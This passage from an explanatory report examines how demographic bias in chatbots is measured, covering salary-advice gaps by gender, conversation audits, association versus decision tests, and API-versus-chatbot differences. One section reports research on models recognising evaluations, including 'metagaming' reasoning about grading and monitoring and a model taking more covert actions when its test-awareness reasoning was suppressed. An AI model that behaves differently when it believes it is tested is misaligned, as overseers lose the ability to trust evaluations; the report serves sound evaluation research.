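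This is useful evidence against a broad drop in quality for one group. If 1% of women's answers had scored a full point lower, their average would have fallen by 0.01 points. That is about 0.2% of a typical score of 4 or 5, which is larger than any difference the researchers found.

But a rating of this kind would probably miss the pay gap. Advice to ask for $97,000 and advice to ask for $100,000 could both be clear, polite and plausible, and both could earn a 5. The judge sees only one of the answers, so it can't compare the figures. There is also no correct figure, since, as Geiger and colleagues point out, a good opening offer depends partly on how hard someone wants to bargain. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the rating, since a simpler answer may gain a point for clarity and lose one for completeness.

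Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale can still show differences in a narrower set of answers. In the Chilean test by Abeliuk and colleagues, a judge rated GPT-4o mini's employment advice about a quarter of a standard deviation more helpful when the user's name suggested high status. The judge's helpfulness ratings correlated at only 0.42 with people's, although people agreed with one another even less.

Counting hedges, which weaken a claim, and boosters, which strengthen it, gave a different view of the same employment advice. Users with low-status names got more of both. The researchers interpreted this combination as patronising, although the counts alone don't establish that.

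Abeliuk and colleagues recommend measuring an answer's language and tone, what it covers, whether its facts change with the user, and any numbers it suggests. They also recommend choosing the measures before seeing the results.

### Searching for differences nobody predicted

In OpenAI's search for differences in style, which Eloundou and colleagues call "axes of difference", GPT-4o proposes the measures only after reading some of the answers. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o judged that the answer to the user with a woman's name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs and was more concise in 51.3%. It more often judged that the answer to the user with a man's name included additional context.

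A pair with no clear difference is a tie and counts as half for each group. The 52.1% could therefore mean that women got the simpler answer in 52.1% of pairs and men in 47.9%, which would be a faint difference across almost all chats. It could also mean that 90% of pairs were ties and women got the simpler answer in 7.1% and men in 2.9%, which would be a strong difference in a small share of chats. Publishing the share of ties would distinguish these cases.

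With 100,000 prompts, 52.1% is at least 13 standard errors from an even split, so chance is not a realistic explanation. But the effect is small, about 0.07 standard deviations if simplicity is normally distributed and there are no ties. The invented pay gap would be 58.4% on the same scale as the 52.1%.

The shifts were smaller for race. Answers to users with Asian names were more formal than answers to users with White names in 50.9% of pairs, and the search found no significant differences between answers to users with Black names and answers to users with White names.

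This search could in principle have found a pay gap if GPT-4o had proposed "suggests a lower salary" as a difference to test. But GPT-4o saw only seven prompts at a time and was told to list only differences that appeared more than once. If 0.5% of prompts were about salaries, only about one batch in 1,900 would contain at least two of them. In a set of career questions where 10% were about pay, about 15% of batches would. The search is therefore much better at finding recurring differences in style than an important difference in a rare kind of answer.

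When people rated two of these features, their ratings had a correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.67 for technical terms but only 0.48 for simple language. In one example, a user wrote "I are to finish this" and asked about the grammar mistake. One answer explained which verb to change, and the other only offered corrected sentences. GPT-4o rated the language of the explanation as definitely simpler, while most people leaned towards the other answer. Eloundou and colleagues call these results a proof of concept and expect that human ratings would be even closer to 50%.

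### Which differences count as harm

A difference between responses isn't necessarily harmful. When users asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, ChatGPT suggested an Asian fusion restaurant to Quynh and an upscale American one to Anne. The judge gave this pair of responses the maximum score for a harmful stereotype, and people gave it 0.65. Other users asked ChatGPT to play Tony Stark from the *Iron Man* films and said hello. It asked Thomas "What's up?" and called Sarah "gorgeous". People scored that pair at 0.72, close to their score for the restaurants, although the restaurant might be a good suggestion and the greeting has no obvious use.

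The question "RRSO is what" is harder to judge. ChatGPT told Stephanie that the letters stand for risk-reducing salpingo-oophorectomy, an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes of people at high risk of cancer. It offered Robert several guesses, including "Regional Radiation Safety Officer", and asked for more context. The judge scored the pair at 0.98 and people scored it at 0.62, so both mostly rated it a harmful stereotype.

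Yet Stephanie got the better answer. RRSO is a real medical abbreviation, and Robert could have been asking because his wife or sister was considering the operation. A stereotype score counts this pair as harmful because the medical answer went to the woman. An accuracy rating would probably count it as worse service for the man. Both measures are reasonable, but they suggest different remedies. The chatbot could avoid the stereotype by giving everyone the vague answer, but to improve the service it should mention the operation to everyone.

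### Personalisation: useful or harmful?

The main argument for letting a name affect an answer is that it may help the user on average. Suppose that an adapted answer suits a fraction *p* of the people with a certain name. Each of them gains *g*, and everyone else with the name loses *l*. Adapting helps on average if

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*

Adapting an answer to a user's name does more good than harm only if more than half of the people with that name want the adapted answer, assuming a good guess helps as much as an unwelcome assumption hurts. If the unwelcome assumption is three times as bad as the good guess is helpful, the share must be more than three quarters.

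Salinas and colleagues give an example in which different treatment might be defensible. A chatbot might give more cautious investment advice to people from racial minorities because race is correlated with wealth. People with little money generally have more reason to avoid risky investments, so the group might do better financially with this advice. The researchers think any such policy should come from a deliberate decision that also considers stigma and paternalism, not from a correlation that a model happened to learn. A wealthy user with a minority-associated name would also get worse advice without knowing why.

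Eloundou and colleagues argue against basing answers on a user's name because a name is not a reliable guide to someone's demographic group. Even a correct guess about the group may be wrong about the person. A chatbot can usually do better by asking what food someone likes or how much risk they can take, or by giving several options. Naming the operation along with other possible meanings of RRSO would help both Stephanie and Robert without using their names.

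Besides salaries, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* examined which other terms of employment the models told people to negotiate. In open-ended answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. These are shares of mentions, so they don't mean that 80% of women were told to negotiate childcare. The share would also be 80% if childcare came up for 4 of 100 women and 1 of 100 men.

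A second experiment avoided this ambiguity by having the models rank the same 25 terms for everyone. The models tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation support higher for men. The researchers also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with being a caregiver or a breadwinner. The gender differences in the rankings closely followed those associations (correlation −0.71, where a negative value means that terms associated with caregiving ranked higher for women).

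The prompts didn't mention children or preferences. Many women might welcome advice about parental leave, but so might many men, and someone who follows the advice may give up a chance to negotiate for shares or a promotion. The researchers point out that chatbots are designed to personalise advice in this way, which makes the stereotype easy to overlook. They also acknowledge that showing an effect on people's careers would require tracking what users do.

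Lower salary advice for women also has a possible defence, because a cautious opening figure might protect some of them from a bad reaction. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because they face discrimination when they push harder. But if chatbots gave lower figures to millions of women, they would help preserve the pay gap, and a user who gets only the lower figure can't weigh the risk herself. It would be better to give women and men the same figure and explain the risk to anyone who asks.

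Abeliuk and colleagues warn that making all answers equal could remove legitimate adaptation to the user's situation, and that current methods for reducing bias can't distinguish this adaptation from a response to the user's status. One way to separate the two would be to state the relevant preference in the prompt. If a woman and a man both say that they have no children and want the highest possible salary, and the chatbot still recommends parental leave more often to the woman, the difference can't reflect a preference she expressed.

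## Whether one test predicts another, or predicts harm in use

Researchers have checked several links between one bias test and another, or between a test and harm in use, and found most of them weak, although some of the comparisons were too small to be conclusive. These links matter because people often read a bias score as evidence about answers that nobody tested. OpenAI's low rate of harmful stereotypes, for example, would be more reassuring if it meant that ChatGPT also gave women and men the same salary advice. Similarly, the gap in car offers is more worrying if it means that real sellers lose money.

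### What a score can stand for

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what researchers say it measures. OpenAI's net rate measures obvious gender stereotypes well, because the judge model's ratings closely followed people's. It is a poor measure of bias in general, since a lower salary figure contains no stereotype for the judge to detect. The 12% gap from the Stanford car prompt with no details is a good measure of how strongly GPT-4 links names with wealth, but a poor guide to the advice a typical buyer would get.

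Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble real use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide it into a test's content, task and context. Conversation audits have realistic content and tasks because real users wrote the messages. Their context is less realistic, since OpenAI supplied a name every time and stopped after one reply. Most targeted tests use invented content and require a short answer in a fixed format. They are usually run through an API, a programming interface that ordinary users never see.

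Agreement between measures is a further check. If two tests measure the same thing, they should put the same models in roughly the same order. Noise can hide this agreement, however. If a test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from an independent repeat, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A weak correlation between two noisy tests doesn't prove that they measure different things. If the true correlation is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only 0.4.

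The most direct comparison would be to score a few dozen models with both a conversation audit and a targeted domain test. The studies below make narrower comparisons, mostly between an abstract test and a more realistic one.

### Abstract tests and realistic writing

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether common bias tests could identify the model that would write the least biased text. They studied how models link gender with 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

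The abstract tests used isolated sentences. In one, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients, and the model must work out whom the pronoun refers to. In another, the model completes a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words. For the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers for a product, and short paragraphs for people learning English. The researchers identified the main character's gender from the pronouns.

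They calculated three scores:

- Stereotype: how much more often the gender matches the majority in that occupation than the minority.
- Neutrality: how far each occupation is from an even split, ignoring the direction.
- Skew: how far the model leans towards men over all occupations.

These scores can differ greatly for the same model. A model that always matched gender to occupational stereotype, making every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, would score 1 for stereotype, 1 for neutrality and 0 for skew. A model that wrote only about men would score 0 for stereotype, 1 for neutrality and 1 for skew. Two researchers who read the same stories could therefore disagree about which model was more biased if they used different scores.

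Lum and colleagues compared each score on an abstract test with the same score on the writing tasks to see whether the tests agreed. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three abstract measures, but on only two of the nine realistic measures (three scores for each writing task). A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased on three of the nine, on average. The researchers saw a similar pattern in four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM.

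Random variation in the texts probably explains little of this. With 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of a Llama model's skew score is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But nine comparisons are few. If they were independent, an abstract test that identified the best model half the time would do so in two or fewer of the nine in about 9% of such studies. They aren't independent, because all three scores for a writing task come from the same texts, so the uncertainty is greater. The study is good evidence against a strong link between the tests, but weaker evidence against a modest one. The models are also several years old.

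The results of the realistic tests didn't agree with one another either. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might write unbalanced customer profiles, which suggests that making a test more realistic doesn't make its result apply to other tasks. This inconsistency also makes it harder to treat the average from a conversation audit as a level of bias that applies to every kind of request.

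### Associations and decisions

Many tests measure associations, such as whether a model links women with family and men with careers. Bai and colleagues adapted one from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair groups with words. In their version, a language model receives a list of words and assigns each to one of two groups. Its score is the share of stereotyped pairings in one set of words plus the share in the other, minus 1. When asked to label words "black" or "white", GPT-4 labeled all eight negative words "black" and all eight positive ones "white", for a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In an example about school subjects, it assigned five of seven sciences to boys and five of seven humanities to girls, for a score of 0.43.

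Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make related decisions. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Across eight models, the decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the associations were, and the two kinds of bias were correlated. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, likewise found in ten models that stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical decisions.

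In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight newer models and got a very different result. The study used 30 Chilean surnames, of which ten suggest elite status, ten are common and ten are rare. The rare surnames help show whether a model responds to status or just to an unusual name. To measure associations, the study gave each model only a surname and had it spread 100 points of probability over universities of different prestige, then over types of secondary school. To measure decisions, it had the models score fictitious applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared under different surnames with the same qualifications.

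The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames on each test. A positive number means that elite surnames did better.

| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
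| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

The correlation between the decision gaps and the association gaps is 0.20 when the decision gaps are in raw score points, and about −0.19 with the standardised figures in the table. Neither figure means much with only eight models. For the first, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.59 to 0.79, which includes a strong positive relationship. The individual rows are better evidence. Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations, but the surname made practically no difference to how they scored applicants. For five of the eight models, the study could rule out a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

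The form of the decision probably explains much of the disagreement with Bai and colleagues. In their test, Julia and Ben had to receive one workshop each, and the researchers had designed the choice to match a stereotype. The Chilean applications listed evidence on four criteria, and the main prompts explained how to weigh them. Gemini's scores were within 1.4 points of the correct total on average, which left little room for a surname to affect them. A guide price similarly limited the effect of a seller's name. But removing the weights did not produce a clear gap, so this explanation is incomplete.

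Abdullah X had also planned to repeat some prompts and try others in English, but only if spending stayed below $6.75, and it had reached $7.10 by the end of the main study. The results therefore apply to one set of Spanish surnames and prompts. They still show that a model can have a strong association that does not appear in its decisions, so a high association score alone is poor evidence of biased decisions.

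### Stereotyped processing behind an acceptable answer

Equal answers can also come from unequal processing. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model generates while reasoning before it answers.

In one version of the task, the model must categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, and then place "Steve". The other version reverses the rule. Both are easy because the prompt gives the rule. In the researchers' example, a model used 64 reasoning tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

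Lee and Lai ran ten such tests with 20 wordings each. In most of the tests, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B used more tokens for pairings that went against the usual association. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for pairings that matched it. Lee and Lai attribute this to safety training that made the model flag or reject sensitive associations.

The study shows that checking only final answers can miss a consistent effect of stereotypes on how a model works, but not that the model treats any user worse. Nobody in the test asked for advice, and the extra 128 tokens of reasoning about Steve did him no harm. The effect might matter if a model had too little time to reason and used the easier association instead, but Lee and Lai did not test this.

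Reasoning may also change the associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning lowers scores on some word association tests, while Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction. An association score from a model that answers immediately may therefore not hold for a chatbot that reasons first.

### Exam scores, grading and salary advice

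One task can reveal differences that another misses. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three tasks while varying sex, ethnicity or migrant status.

The first was a multiple-choice exam with 1,800 questions in 18 subjects. The prompt gave the model an identity, such as "You are a female", to test whether its accuracy changed. Only five of 720 comparisons were statistically significant, and two remained so after correction. Chance alone can produce about 36 significant results at the usual 5% threshold, so the exam provided essentially no evidence of bias.

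For the second task, the user stated their sex, answered a question and asked whether the answer was correct. Where the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong ones. A woman who is told that her wrong answer is right has received worse help, even though a higher approval rate looks like favourable treatment.

The third task was to suggest an opening salary request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were significant. The models often suggested substantially lower figures to women than to men, and mostly suggested lower figures to refugees than to expatriates. The researchers also combined the identities with the highest average figures into one persona and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 tests, the models suggested significantly more to the "male Asian expatriate" than to the "female Hispanic refugee".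 The researchers chose this pair after seeing the earlier results, so the comparison shows how large the combined gap can get rather than how large it typically is.

One of the models was GPT-4o mini, which also produced most of the detailed results in OpenAI's audit. The model had a very low rate of harmful gender stereotypes in that audit, yet 21 of its 100 salary comparisons were statistically significant, when chance would produce about five. This is fairly direct evidence that a low score in a conversation audit doesn't rule out unequal salary advice to the chatbot's own users. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI used names while the salary prompts stated the user's identity, and three in ten of the salary comparisons were between types of migrant, which OpenAI did not study.

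The comparison between the three tasks is also flawed, because the exam varied the model's identity while the other tasks varied the user's. The exam might have produced few differences because models ignore an identity they are told to adopt, rather than because they treat everyone equally when answering factual questions. The share of significant comparisons also depends on how much the answers vary and how many there are, so the 27.8% figure doesn't measure the size of the pay gap.

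### The model and the product

ChatGPT adds its own instructions to the underlying model and may switch between models, search the web or retrieve stored memories. Researchers who use the API can control only some of this.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the API and chatbot versions by sending identical questions to both. From March to May 2026, they tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, five times each. They opened a new chat for every question and submitted it to both within seconds, so that a model update could not affect only one of them.

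Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The order of the seven systems also changed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.52. One benchmark, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). With 200 questions, those differences amount to about three questions and six, so the reversal shows how easily a close ranking can change but is only modest evidence about which model is less biased.

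The researchers tried to recreate the chatbots' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions. The average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the answers or the amount of reasoning did not reliably close it either. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chatbot always used the same version of a model, so part of the gap may come from different models rather than from the rest of the chatbot product.

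Wang and colleagues switched off memory so that earlier chats could not affect the results. This limits what their study can show about demographic bias, because memory is one of the main ways a chatbot learns a user's name. OpenAI's audit found about twice as much stereotyping when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, which suggests that how the chatbot gets the name can matter a good deal. A convincing test of the product would use accounts that differ only in the stored name and put the same questions to each in the normal interface. It would also need more repeats, since the chatbots' answers were less consistent than the API's.

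### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about grading or monitoring when it continued real past conversations, but did so more often in some purpose-built tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming" and used a model to detect it and estimate whether it had changed the result.

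OpenAI's measure counts only recognition of a test that the model put into words. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic research that looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. Those signs appeared in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. Recognition can also change behaviour. One model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, suppressed its reasoning about being in a test.

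Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as a model's average score in situations that look like tests minus its average score in situations that look like ordinary use. They also prove that an overall average can't reveal this difference. Suppose one chatbot gives women and men the same salary figure in an obvious test but suggests $4,000 less to women in ordinary chats, while another suggests $2,000 less to women in both. If half the prompts look like tests, both chatbots have an average gap of $2,000, and only comparing the two kinds of prompt can distinguish them.

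None of this evidence is about demographic bias, so its importance here is uncertain. Recognising a test seems more likely to make a model hide a bias than to make it suggest lower prices to Black sellers, so it is a bigger problem for studies that find no gap than for the Stanford results. It might also make a model overcorrect, which could partly explain some of the results favouring Black applicants. The disguised rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran are a useful check on these effects, and they still showed no significant gap.

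### From an answer to a harm

Even a perfectly realistic test measures what a chatbot writes, not what happens to the user. For salary advice, the path has at least two further steps. The user must ask for a different amount because of the advice, and the employer must pay a different amount because of the request. If the effects are proportional and the same for women and men, then

gap in pay = gap in advice × share carried into the request × share carried into pay

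Suppose the chatbot suggests that women request a salary $3,000 lower than it suggests for men. If users change their requests by half of any change in the advice, and employers change their offers by 40% of any change in the request, women's offers will be $600 lower. If users ignore the advice, they lose nothing. The loss could exceed $600 if employers respond differently to women and men, or if the lower starting salary also reduces later raises.

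The chatbot's effect also depends on what users would have done without it. Suppose women would have asked for $90,000 and men for $100,000. If the chatbot advises women to ask for $97,000 and men to ask for $100,000, and everyone follows the advice, it treats women worse than men but still shrinks the gap in requests from $10,000 to $3,000. A chatbot can therefore discriminate without increasing inequality, and neither testing method measures its effect on inequality.

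The bias tests described so far examine only the chatbot's answers, not how those answers affect people. Lum and colleagues, for example, argue that stereotyped bedtime stories could influence which jobs children think are open to them, but they studied only the stories, not any children. The size of the harm is therefore unknown, and not necessarily small.

Some relevant evidence comes from automated tools used at work. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Vyoma Raman and colleagues cite research showing that human oversight often fails to prevent bias, and they criticise a New York City law for exempting tools that have such oversight. This suggests that people who supervise a tool may not correct its errors, but it may not apply to a graduate asking a chatbot about pay, who can ignore the answer or ask someone else, and whose own income depends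 on the decision.

An experiment could measure the first step. Researchers would generate salary advice under women's and men's names, assign it at random to people preparing for a negotiation, and record what they ask for. The experiment would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, if the advice differs by 3%, people's requests shift by half that difference, and requests have a standard deviation of 20%. Measuring the effect on actual pay would take more people and more time.

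### What companies should evaluate and disclose

Raman and colleagues divide responsibility between providers and deployers because fairness depends on how people use a model. A provider makes a general-purpose model available to others, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it inside an organisation. OpenAI is both, since it sells access to its models and runs ChatGPT.

| Role | What to evaluate | What to disclose |
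|---|---|---|
| Provider | How choices in training affect fairness later, and whether safeguards withstand attempts to get around them | Which companies use the model and for what |
| Deployer | The product before and after release, with real and artificial data, by both its own staff and outsiders | Which demographic groups use it, how it stores and uses personal information, and what people use it for |

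This division makes sense for bias testing. OpenAI can audit ChatGPT conversations, but it may not know that a customer has built a hiring tool on the same model, or what instructions and applicant data the tool uses. The customer knows these details, so it is better placed to run a targeted test with its own job advertisements and application forms. If the provider disclosed which companies use its model for hiring, outside researchers would know where to look for problems that several products share.

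Recording users' ethnicity, sexuality or immigration status could expose them to surveillance, so Raman and colleagues recommend collecting as little of this data as possible, storing it separately from other data, and restricting access to auditors and public agencies where necessary. They also want requirements to depend on a company's resources and the possible harm, because rules that only large companies can afford could strengthen those companies' position. They support their proposals with argument and a few past cases in which public audits led companies to change their products, but not with a trial of the whole system.

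Raman and colleagues would base the main assessment of harm on real data and use artificial prompts as a supplement, to isolate particular problems in the model. That seems right for common requests. For rare and serious ones, such as whether to offer a patient an opioid, a deployer may have too few real conversations before release and may have to rely more on a targeted test.

They also recommend letting users report harmful answers, but warn that people often don't realise they have been affected. This is a particular problem with demographic bias. A woman who gets a suggestion of $97,000 has no way of knowing that a man would have got $100,000, so she has nothing to report. Someone has to generate both answers and compare them to find the gap.
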